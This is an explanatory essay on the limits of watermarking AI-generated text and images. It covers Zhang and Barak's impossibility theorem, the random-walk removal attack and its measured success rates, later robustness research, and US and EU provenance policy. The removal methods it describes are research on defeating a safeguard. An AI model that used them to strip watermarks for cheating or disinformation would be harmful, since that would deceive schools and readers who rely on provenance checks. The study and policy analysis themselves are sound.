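# Hanlin Zhang and Boaz Barak on the limits of watermarks in AI provenance policy

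## What Zhang and Barak told policymakers, and the US measures of 2023

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer adds to an AI model's text, images or audio so that a detector can later identify them as the model's output. In 2023 the US government took up watermarks as one way to address the risks of synthetic content. That November, Hanlin Zhang and Boaz Barak of Harvard, with four other computer scientists, published *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023). They proved that, under stated assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark, even with less computing power than the model itself needs. They hoped that policymakers would set their expectations accordingly.

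### How watermarks work

In a short talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) introduced the idea with the example of a student who has ChatGPT write an assigned essay, hands it in and possibly gets an A. Now suppose the company behind the chatbot has watermarked its model. A language model picks its words partly at random, from many continuations that would do about equally well. Aaronson, who devised an early scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022, describes the trick in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* as replacing some of that randomness with choices that only look random and in fact favor certain word combinations. Readers don't notice the pattern, but the professor can send the essay to the company's server, where a detector finds it. The student then gets an F.

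The pattern depends on a secret key, which is random data that the company keeps to itself. The detector needs the same key, so only the company, or someone it trusts, can run the check. Other schemes have a public detector that anyone can use. The theorem covers both kinds, but Barak concentrated on the secret kind because it is harder to attack. A student without the key cannot test whether an altered essay would pass.

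The detector relies on a statistical test, so it will sometimes be wrong. Its false positive rate, the chance that it flags content the watermarked model did not produce, may be the number that matters most to a school. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of the paper, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) point out that professors might routinely check hundreds or thousands of submissions. At a rate of 5 percent, a common statistical threshold and the one used in the paper's experiments, checking a thousand honest essays would produce about fifty false accusations. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of even one false accusation among those essays would be about 1 percent.

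The company draws the secret key at random, independently of anything a person writes, so it can cap the false positive rate without knowing how people write. "AI detectors" that guess from a text's style have no such guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found several of them biased against non-native writers of English.

None of this protects a watermark from removal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that ends every answer with a statement that an AI wrote it. A detector that looks for the statement would make few mistakes, but anyone could defeat it by deleting the statement. They therefore distinguish between strong and weak watermarks. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes. It must at least survive copying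 and pasting, and a better one might survive edits to a certain share of the words or small shifts in the color of each pixel.

A weak watermark will catch a student who submits a chatbot's essay unchanged, but not one who keeps altering the text until the watermark is gone and will accept a different essay as long as it would get the same grade. Only a strong watermark would stop the second student, and the theorem rules out strong watermarks.

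### The commitments of July and the order of October

The first of the US measures came on July 21, 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. In the fifth, the companies agreed to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Provenance here means the record of where content came from and how it was changed.

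The pledge covered audio and visual content but not text, so the student's essay fell outside it. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It also excluded content that nobody would mistake for reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The signal or record had to identify the service or model, but not the user. The companies also promised tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems.

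The document does not define how robust a watermark had to be. If "robust" meant "strong" as Zhang and colleagues define it, no company could keep the promise by watermarking alone wherever the theorem's assumptions hold. But the text does not require that reading, and the words "or both" allowed a company to rely on provenance records without using a watermark.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Its definition of watermarking covers text as well as photos, videos and audio clips. The order defines watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" to verify the output's authenticity or facts about its provenance, modification or conveyance (Federal Register, 2023).

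What Biden then required, in section 4.5, was mostly paperwork, and all of it fell on federal bodies:

- The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on existing standards and methods for authenticating content, tracking its provenance, detecting synthetic content and labeling it, "such as using watermarking".
- Within 180 days of that report, Commerce was to develop guidance on the tools and practices available.
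- Within a further 180 days the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies, was to issue guidance on labeling and authenticating the content that agencies themselves produce or publish. The stated aim was public confidence in official government content.
- The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them to take account of the guidance.

This section did not require any company to watermark anything. A requirement for the private sector would most likely have come through the purchasing rules, but the section only called for considering a change to them. The timetable was also slow, with OMB's guidance due as late as June 2025 if each step took the full time allowed.

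### What the authors asked for

Ten days after Biden signed the order, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) explained the new preprint in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a post on the blog of Harvard's Kempner Institute. Their advice to governments takes up one sentence of the conclusion and part of a closing note. They wrote that future regulations should rest on "realistic assessments of what watermarking schemes are and are not able to achieve". They expected that a determined adversary would probably get past any watermark, and that this would become easier because more capable models are better at judging and altering content, while greater capability does not make a watermark easier to embed.

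Edelman and colleagues neither opposed nor recommended watermarking requirements in the post, and they named no law, order or company pledge. Anyone who applies their result to the July commitments or to later legislation is therefore making their own inference, though often a reasonable one. In the note, they also defended publishing an attack. They said that their method was general but slow, that they had implemented it for text while the watermarks then in wide use were on images, and that they gave no recipe for adapting it. They thought malicious actors were unlikely to use it, and hoped that the builders of generative models and the policymakers regulating them would take the findings into account.

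The authors were consistently positive about weak watermarks, within limits. The blog post gives the example of keeping AI-generated material from accidentally entering the training data of later models, where nobody is trying to remove the watermark. Edelman and colleagues added that most settings with a real adversary need a strong watermark. In December 2023, Barak told an audience at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, that weak watermarking can still be useful for several applications, but that people usually mean strong watermarking when they use the word. If Barak was right, much of the public discussion was about a kind of watermark that cannot exist under the theorem's assumptions.

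The list of uses had grown by the 2024 ICML paper, in which Zhang and colleagues allow that a weak watermark can make it more expensive or inconvenient to produce misinformation or cheat on an assignment, and can help trace the exact text or image to which a developer applied it. This is a real concession, because Barak uses cheating to explain the whole problem. A weak watermark has some use for a school that wants to deter most students, but not for one that wants to stop even the most motivated student.

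The paper's concluding remarks, in an appendix, also make a point that the blog post omits and that probably matters more for policy than anything about removal. Zhang and colleagues write that in many cases of disinformation, the crucial thing is to "verify the data's source rather than to confirm whether AI generated it". For example, someone reading a forged newspaper story needs to know whether the newspaper published it. A forgery typed by hand does the same damage as one from a chatbot but has no watermark to detect. Zhang and colleagues mention cryptography as another way to establish provenance, which is the idea behind signing content at its source, but they do not develop it or name a standard.

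A University of Pennsylvania website hosts slides on *Watermarks in the Sand*. In them, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues give several reasons to want watermarks: combating misinformation, automated phishing and academic cheating, and keeping synthetic data out of training. They keep the distinction between weak and strong watermarks and mention no policy measure.

### "Typically difficult to remove"

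The executive order is the only government text that Zhang and colleagues quote. They open the ICML paper with the order's definition of watermarking and do not comment on it. The wording does not support reading this as a refutation, with the government asking for marks that are hard to remove and the mathematicians proving that none exist.

A strong watermark has to hold against every attacker with limited computing power, so that an attacker can remove it only by spoiling the output. The order's phrase "typically difficult to remove" describes a lower standard. "Typically" allows for exceptions, the order doesn't specify how much effort counts as "difficult", and its definition doesn't mention the quality of what remains after removal. Most people who pass a picture along only copy, crop or compress it. A watermark that survives this can fairly be called typically difficult to remove,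 and even a weak watermark can survive it. The phrase is also only a description within a definition, and Section 4.5 contains no test that a watermark had to pass.

The theorem does bear on verification, the purpose given in the definition. Suppose an agency runs a detector on a suspicious video. If the detector finds a watermark and its false positive rate is low, the agency has good evidence that the model produced the video, and the possibility of removing watermarks does not weaken that evidence. If the detector finds nothing, the video may show a real event, come from a model that never had a watermark, or come from a watermarked model and have had its watermark removed. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, better watermarks will not let the agency rule out removal, which is most likely when someone has a motive to deceive.

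Removal is a smaller worry for the most concrete task in the order, labeling the government's own content. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is about removing labels, but a forger who wants to pass off a fake as an official statement needs to add a convincing one.

### What became of the federal guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published some of the work ordered in section 4.5. It released a draft report on April 29, 2024, which NIST's web page *Synthetic Content* connects to the first of the four tasks. The final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* by Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024), followed on November 20. As its subtitle indicates, the report is an overview of technical approaches, not a set of requirements.

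President Trump revoked the order two months later, on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The White House (2025) notified Congress of the revocation that March. NIST has kept the report in its catalogue, and anyone may still use it. OMB appears never to have issued the guidance on labeling official content, which was not yet due when the order was revoked.

OMB did issue a different memo in March 2024, under section 10.1 of the order, on how agencies should use AI (OMB 2024). The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a version that the trade outlet MeriTalk described as "largely pursuing the same goals". That continuity concerns agencies' use of AI and is not evidence that the plan for labeling official content survived. The July 2023 commitments were separate from the order, so its revocation did not formally affect them. The companies had said they intended to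 keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Text watermarks have since moved from research into products. In August 2026 Aaronson reported that Anthropic had announced watermarking for the output of its Claude models, apparently to comply with EU rules, and that Google already had a similar scheme in all its Gemini text models. The authors' 2023 remark that the watermarks in wide use were on images is therefore out of date, but their theorem still applies. Aaronson, who welcomed the announcement, cited the theorem as a reason to expect that no method for language models will be completely foolproof.

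Barak and Zhang seem to have made no public comment on these deployments. Neither appears in the discussion under Aaronson's post, and as of early October, none of Barak's recent entries on the blog *Windows on Theory* were about watermarking (Barak 2026).

As for the professor with a suspect essay, Aaronson noted that Google heavily restricts who may use its detector, and that Anthropic had promised detection for everyone but was still building the service. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that in November most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's watermark.

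## The case that a determined person can remove any watermark

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem by giving a procedure for removing any watermark covered by their assumptions. The remover starts with a watermarked answer and the prompt that produced it. The remover does not have the secret key, need not know which scheme the company uses, and can use models much weaker than the company's.

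### The argument

If a watermark detector has a low false positive rate, most good answers to a prompt carry no watermark. Because the company draws its key at random, a rate of 1 percent means that at most 1 percent of the possible keys would make the detector flag any given essay. Averaged over the keys, at least 99 percent of the good essays on a topic are therefore unmarked. No design can avoid this without raising the risk of falsely accusing people.

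The remover needs to find only one of those unmarked essays. Earlier researchers mostly tried to remove watermarks by rewording a text while keeping its meaning. Zhang and colleagues require only that the new text answer the prompt as well as the original did.

The remover turns the marked essay into an unmarked one using two tools that the proof assumes are available. A quality oracle is any means of judging how well an output answers its prompt. A perturbation oracle is any means of making small random changes that preserve quality often enough for the method to work. The remover repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it only if the essay is still at least as good as the original. This process is a random walk on a graph in which each acceptable essay is a point and a line joins any two essays that are one small change apart.

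If the lines connect every point to every other and the walk does not fall into a fixed cycle, then after enough steps, the chance of ending at any particular essay no longer depends on where the walk began. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

The key affects only the starting essay, since neither the changes nor the quality checks use it. After the mixing time, the remover's essay is therefore almost independent of the key, and the detector will flag it at about the false positive rate, as it would any unrelated essay. If a school lowers that rate to protect honest students, the remover becomes slightly more likely to succeed.

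### Theorem 2 and its worked example

The paper's Theorem 2 puts numbers on this. Let e be the false positive rate. The remover succeeds if the detector misses the final answer and that answer is at least as good as the original. Under the theorem's conditions, this happens with probability of about

(1 − e) / 2.

The number of changes the remover has to try is at most proportional to T / p, where T is the longest mixing time for any of the models and prompts covered, and p is the chance that a change preserves the output's quality. Halving p doubles this limit because the remover has to throw away more changes.

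Zhang and colleagues work through the case where e is 1/10 and p is 1/2. The probability of success is then (1 − 1/10) / 2 = 9/20, or 45 percent. The highest possible probability is 1 − e, or 90 percent, because the detector might flag even an answer written from scratch one time in ten.

A 45 percent chance is well below the "probability close to one" in the paper's informal summary because the calculation is simplified. Theorem 2 assumes that the walk works when the original answer is at least of median quality among the answers the watermarked model could give. About half of the answers meet that condition, and the calculation counts the rest as failures, even though removal might work for them too.

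Theorem 6, in the appendix, replaces the median with any percentile v, which changes the factor of one half to 1 − v/100. Setting v to 5 in the same example gives 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent. Two further corrections, for stopping the walk early and for discarding too many changes, become small if the remover allows enough attempts. Lowering v requires the walk to mix over a wider range of quality levels. This seems to add only modestly to the assumption, which is already demanding at the top of the range, where acceptable answers are scarcest.

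### The experiments of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on three published text schemes, using Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to continue news articles. They measured the watermark by its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds the average for unmarked text. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5 percent. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5, and from 3.5 to 0.7.

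OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to 1 (strongly prefers the altered text). The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight loss of quality.

These results are a proof of concept, and the design favored success in some ways. The researchers chose the number of changes so that the average would cross the threshold, and they averaged the quality scores only over texts where removal had worked. For the first scheme, the final average is so close to the threshold of 1.645 that many individual texts probably stayed above it.

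However, a z-score threshold of 1.645 makes watermarks easier to detect than a stricter one would. If scores follow a normal curve, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would require a threshold of about 4.3. The third scheme's average score was below that before anyone had altered the text.

One control supports the claim that the remover can be weaker than the model that wrote the watermarked text. The researchers had the small model used to make the changes write 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. A model that could not have written the articles could therefore still alter them acceptably when something else checked the quality.

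Zhang and colleagues also tested two image schemes. After the attack, the average p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a signal in an unmarked image, rose from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one scheme and 0.21 for the other. GPT-4's quality scores were −0.09 and −0.14. They call the image results preliminary, partly because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the ones that made them, and concede that their method is "not very efficient".

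### Does the walk mix fast enough?

The theorem assumes, but does not prove for any real model, that repeated small changes will make the result independent of the original output in a reasonable time. If that took longer than anyone could wait, the theorem would still be true, but a person trying to remove the watermark would fail.

The main empirical challenge is *Sandcastles in the Storm*, by Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles. They could not calculate the mixing time because there are too many possible texts, so they looked for traces of the starting point instead. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two original answers the altered text had come from. If the walk had mixed, the models would have done no better than chance, but they identified the right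 origin in all 4,555 tests.

Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest one reason a remover might not be able to reach every good answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. Most drafts halfway between them would be a muddle, so a remover who accepts only good drafts might never get from one story to the other.

Zhang and colleagues had argued that the assumption should hold wherever watermarking is possible, since a watermark also needs a large set of good answers to choose from. This reply seems incomplete, because the walk must move between good answers in small steps, and a prompt could have many good answers that are too far apart for that.

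However, the tracing test does not show whether a watermark survives, because a remover needs only a version of the same story without the watermark. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, removal succeeded 26 percent of the time on average even though the origin was always traceable. Their result means that the theorem's guarantee probably does not apply to attacks of the length they tried, but it does not mean that the watermarks were safe.

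### Can the remover judge quality?

Zhang and colleagues rely on the rule of thumb that checking an answer is no harder than producing it. If so, a model that can write a good essay can also grade one, and the watermarked model could serve as its own quality oracle. They do not formally prove this rule.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the rule against 795 human judgments of altered texts. The best automated judge scored 77 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a text. Errors at that rate add up over a long series of changes. Ten volunteers reviewed samples of the successful removals and found that about 60 percent of the texts had become worse. The average success rate was 26 percent, but only about 10 percent when counting just the removals that preserved quality.

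This is good evidence that removal in 2025 was harder than the theorem might suggest, but 10 percent is probably too low a figure for a determined person. That figure averages over seven ways of altering text, some of which hardly ever worked, and a determined person would use the best one. After human review, the best result was 49 percent against one scheme and about 23 and 18 percent against the other two. Harel-Canada and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few reviewers, and the judges were mostly models from 2024. The quality oracle can also be a person, such as a student who reads the essay.

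### What if the meaning changes, or only one answer is right?

A remover who preserves quality may still change what the text says. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues answer that this usually doesn't matter to the remover. Someone who asks for a fake newspaper story about an event wants a convincing story about that event, and the incidental details can vary. If a detail matters, they can put it in the prompt, and then the model can't vary it to carry a watermark either.

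They add that the theorem could not hold in general without this freedom. For example, a model writing a story might place its watermark in the characters' names and looks, and changing them might be the only way to remove it.

The answer is convincing for essays and propaganda. It is weaker for someone who finds out what they want only by reading the output, such as an analyst who asks an open question and then needs to keep the particular findings. The analyst could add those findings to the definition of quality, but the attack would then have a much smaller set of acceptable answers to move through.

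At the extreme, a prompt has only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Any change would make the answer worse, so the removal procedure fails, but there is no watermark to remove. Mantri and Wang (2026) explain in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, their notes on a lecture at MIT, that a person and a model would give the same answer, so a detector would either wrongly flag the person's answer or miss the model's.

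Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, constructed a watermark that works when a fixed share of the words offer about as much choice as a coin flip. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, it survives random replacement of just under half of the words.

They also give a simple example of why one cannot hope for much more. Suppose the answer is a long string of coin flips, each written as "Zero" or "One". By changing at most half of the words, a remover can produce at least half of all possible strings. The detector must either miss some of these or flag at least half of all random strings, which would make it useless. The 2023 theorem relies on the same conflict between robustness and false accusations, but this example involves no quality oracle or mixing time.

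### Do better models favor the remover?

Zhang and colleagues predict that better models will make watermarks easier to remove, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. A prompt has a million good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only one text in a million meets. On average, one good answer is left, so a model able to find it would have no choices in which to place a watermark. They stress that their own procedure does not work this way and that the models of November 2023 could not have done the calculation.

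Later evidence is thin but mostly fits the prediction. For images, *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that 95 to 100 percent of watermarks survived ordinary edits with an older AI editor, but only 16 to 75 percent survived edits with a newer one. These edits were not attempts to remove the watermarks, so the result also casts doubt on weak watermarks that are meant to survive everyday use.

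In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an older and a newer OpenAI model rewrite watermarked text. No scheme they evaluated remained reliably detectable after either model's rewriting. This supports pessimism about watermarks more than it supports the idea that newer models are better at removing them, since the older model was already good enough to defeat reliable detection.

The prediction could also partly fail if checking remains harder than writing for language models. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that it may be harder because models' training rewards fluent text and includes few examples of criticism and revision. In that case, better writing alone would not give the remover a better judge. It would still help a remover who has an equally good model with no watermark, since they could generate a new answer instead of removing the watermark.

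### Later limits and guarantees

Three of the original six authors, Danilo Francati, Daniele Venturi and Giuseppe Ateniese, have since found a limit that needs neither of the 2023 oracles. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies watermarks that work like error-correcting codes, storing the signal as a string of bits in the output. If a remover can change more than half of the bits, no detector can both reliably recognize the altered signal and avoid flagging random content, because flipping each bit with a probability of one half turns any string into random noise. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three quarters for four symbols.

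The limit is exact, since Francati and colleagues also give a construction that tolerates any smaller share of random changes. The 2023 theorem covers every kind of watermark but does not specify how much has to change. The newer result is easier to check against a real system. In one recent image scheme, a single routine edit changed about half of the bits and erased the watermark while leaving the picture visually intact.

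Some positive results exist, all for weak watermarks. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a watermark can survive any edits up to a fixed share of the text, even if an adversary chooses them. That share is tiny and shrinks with roughly the seventh power of a number that reflects how much freedom the model has, so halving that number cuts the tolerated edits by a factor of about 128. This result is consistent with the 2023 theorem, which allows the remover to change as much of the text as necessary.

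Recent tests suggest that Francati and colleagues are too optimistic about watermarks in text. They think text is the safer medium because removing a watermark from it typically takes extensive edits that alter the content. Luan and colleagues found that the rewritten texts in their tests kept much of their meaning. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), a single rewrite by a small open model cut the share of texts detected to between a quarter and a third, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These tests used plain rewriting instead of the slow procedure of 2023, so doubts about mixing times don't apply to them.

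Some papers report that watermarks partly survive rewriting. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), the detector still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.87 after three rounds of rewriting. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one. But Luan and colleagues warn that a high AUC does not by itself imply useful detection at the low false positive rate a school needs. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that longer texts recover some of the signal that rewriting weakens, but in the 2023 experiments, removal also worked on long texts.

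### Watermarks in meaning

Francati and colleagues expect that making code-based watermarks much more robust will take new ideas, possibly using the meaning or structure of the content. Several research groups have been trying to use meaning to watermark text. In a typical scheme, the model drafts several candidate sentences, and a second program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The secret key selects regions of this space of meanings, and the model keeps a sentence that falls in one of them. The detector counts how many sentences of a suspect text fall in the selected regions. Replacing words with synonyms should usually leave a sentence in the same region.

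Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, removed such watermarks from between 33 and 48 percent of documents across four schemes, and from 11 percent under their own hardened design. They counted a removal only if the new text scored at least 90 percent on a measure of preserved content, and they set the false positive rate at 5 percent. The hardened design somewhat lowers the quality of the watermarked text.

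An 11 percent success rate is a real improvement, and it makes the 2023 result less applicable in practice to people who must keep the content of a particular text. But Diaa and colleagues set their remover a harder task than Zhang and colleagues did, because it had to preserve the text's meaning. A student who would accept a different argument that earned the same grade can change the meaning as well as the words.

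## The case for requiring watermarks anyway

The best-known defenders of watermarking do not dispute that reworking an essay can often remove its watermark. Aaronson writes that a little extra work, such as translating the text, can remove the kind Claude uses. He still welcomed Anthropic's announcement and sent his readers to a long defense of it, *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They argue that most people will never bother to remove a watermark, that a well-designed one has no downside for users, and that a rule covering every company protects the first to comply from losing customers.

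### Will people bother?

Mowshowitz bases his view of human effort on Pangram, a commercial AI detector that works from a text's style and needs no watermark. Anyone can use it, so a cheat could keep revising a draft until Pangram rated it as human. He reports that almost nobody does this and that people get caught. This is an informal observation, and he would not hear about the people who revised successfully. His claim is also more plausible for homework than for an organized disinformation campaign, which could set up a removal process once and use it on everything.

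Mowshowitz adds that removing a watermark makes the offense worse, because a student who does so can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. A student who instead rewrites everything in their own words has done much of what the school wanted. His main worry is that someone will remove the watermark and then cite the clean result as a defense, but he replies that Pangram and human readers would still recognize the text as AI writing. Relying on them gives up some of the watermark's advantage, since nobody can cap the error rate of judgments based on style in advance. One commenter under Aaronson's post complained that Pangram had attributed to AI large parts of a children's book written by the commenter's wife.

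### Why a watermark need not lower quality

Alex Meiburg, another commenter on Aaronson's post, explains the idea with an example, simplified here. A model drafts two versions of its next sentence, and a coin toss decides which to keep. On average, the result is as good as a single draft. The coin can be replaced with a secret rule that labels every possible sentence "heads" or "tails" in a way that looks random. If exactly one draft is labeled heads, the model keeps that one. Otherwise it keeps the first.

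Each sentence is still one the model might well have written anyway, but about three quarters of them are now heads, compared with half in other text. A 40-sentence text would have about 30 heads instead of 20, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A 100-sentence text would have about 75 instead of 50, or 5 standard deviations above. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would usually miss the shorter text and catch the longer one.

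Real schemes choose word by word, so they make many more choices per page. Aaronson's scheme makes these choices without regard to the prompt, so the detector does not need to know what the user asked.

John Gruber objects in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) that developers use randomness to make prose better, and that randomness serving another purpose must make it at least slightly worse. His objection has some merit for schemes that raise the probability of favored words, but it fails for schemes that keep the model's probabilities and change only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that Claude's watermark is of the second kind.

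Anthropic also cites tests by Google DeepMind, which served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mowshowitz puts the test's size at 20 million. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* objects that Anthropic insists on exactness in code while treating different words in prose as "equally good". Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of prose, and a writer may care about a word choice that most users would not notice. But an unwatermarked model also chooses between such words at random, so the objection seems to be to any writing with language models.

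### The problem of going first

Aaronson worked out his watermarking scheme at OpenAI in the fall of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. By Aaronson's account, the company's leaders decided against deploying it mainly because they feared that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor without a watermark. Each company might have been willing to watermark if all of them did, but none wanted to be the only one. Aaronson hoped that California would solve this with a mandate, but the state's mandate covered only audiovisual content, not text. He credits the EU with finally getting watermarks deployed.

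The reaction to Anthropic's announcement suggests that OpenAI's fear had some basis. Many users were angry, and Mowshowitz thinks it was unfortunate for Anthropic that it announced first. But Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 without comparable protest, and no law had required it to. A mandate was therefore not necessary, at least for a company that drew little attention to the practice. A mandate does, however, prevent users from avoiding watermarks by switching to another large provider covered by the same rule.

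### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging this, providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the legal text.

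The paragraph does not mention watermarks. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines treat them as one possible technique, alongside metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. The duty also exempts assistive editing that does not substantially alter the user's material, as AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* explains.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before that date until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

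The Act makes each provider responsible only for its own outputs, and only as far as is technically feasible. Alex Selby, commenting on Aaronson's post, says that the EU is "asking the impossible" because it wants people to be able to tell whether any text came from an AI. That may describe the hope behind the law, but the legal duty is narrower. If nobody can build a strong watermark, as the theorem implies under its assumptions, the Act does not require one. A company with a good weak watermark would probably not break the law just because a determined person removed it.

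The drawback is that the legal text sets no minimum level of robustness. A provider with a poor watermark can say that a robust one is infeasible, and regulators then have to know the field well enough to disagree. The standard will also rise if watermarks in meaning, such as the hardened design of Diaa and colleagues, become practical, because more will then be "technically feasible".

### What the Code of Practice adds

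The European Commission published the final Code on June 10, 2026, and calls it voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but signatories accept much more specific duties.

The Code calls for two marks on audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata (the subject of the next section) and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models work with) does not need even that. Logging and fingerprinting are optional and do not suffice alone. A signatory may later replace these measures with one or more other techniques if it can prove to regulators that they perform at least as well.

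Under the first part of the robustness measure, marks should survive ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For text, the list includes word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation. It is surprising that paraphrasing is included, given how poorly text watermarks fared in the rewriting tests by Luan and colleagues. For now, text providers probably satisfy this part only because it, too, applies "to the extent technically feasible".

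Signatories must also assess how well their marks withstand deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification. They decide which threats are plausible and measure success by whether the system detects tampering. This measure works better for forgery than for removal, because a removed watermark leaves nothing to check.

The Code sets no pass mark. Signatories test before launch and regularly afterwards, and they report error rates. They don't have to involve outside experts, and they may use internal benchmarks until recognized ones emerge, so two companies could both report robust watermarks based on results that nobody can compare.

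The rules on detectors are more concrete. Signatories must offer detection free of charge, though small providers may charge heavy users, and the public must have access wherever it may encounter the content. But because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may limit its plain-text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups. Any such limit is supposed to be temporary. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

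### Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method uses the secret key and the few preceding words to settle each choice of word. Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. An EU rule has therefore changed the text that users receive everywhere.

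The company acknowledges the watermark's weaknesses. Short passages contain too few word choices for confident detection, and factual passages leave less room to vary the wording. Code generally carries less of the signal than prose. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark entirely, but a complete rewrite will.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a support page the company keeps up to date, listed 19 models with text watermarks. Six older ones may not carry the watermark reliably in every configuration. Detection was still in private preview, open to the kinds of organizations the Code names and to some businesses with their own duties under the Act. A professor might therefore get access through a university, but a student who wanted to check an essay before handing it in generally could not.

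Google has more to mark, because Gemini also produces audio and video. Its SynthID system covers both, along with text and photos, according to a United Nations University article. Mowshowitz calls Google's text detector public, but Aaronson describes it as heavily restricted. Both men wrote in August that OpenAI planned to follow, and Mowshowitz expected it to miss the deadline.

### False accusations

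Sean Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce its watermark. How much this protects honest students depends on the false positive rate, and the Code sets no maximum for that rate.

Selby notes that checking a text against every company's scheme weakens the statistical evidence, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. The table shows the average number of human-written essays, out of 1,000, that at least one detector would flag if the detectors err independently.

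| False positive rate of each detector | One detector | Twenty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 | about 640 |
| 1 percent | 10 | about 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Suppose the school also receives 100 essays from Claude and a single detector catches 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector flags 140 essays, more than a third of them wrongly. With a rate of one in 100,000, nearly every flag is correct, but a threshold that strict would miss more short or edited essays from Claude.

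How strict a watermark test should be depends on the consequences of a flag. A commenter on *Is Text Watermarking a Lost Cause?* who had analyzed audio watermarks distinguished between what will hold up in court, what justifies a threatening letter, and what is enough to enforce an internal rule. The commenter thought watermarks were a lost cause analytically but workable "socially and legally for quite some time".

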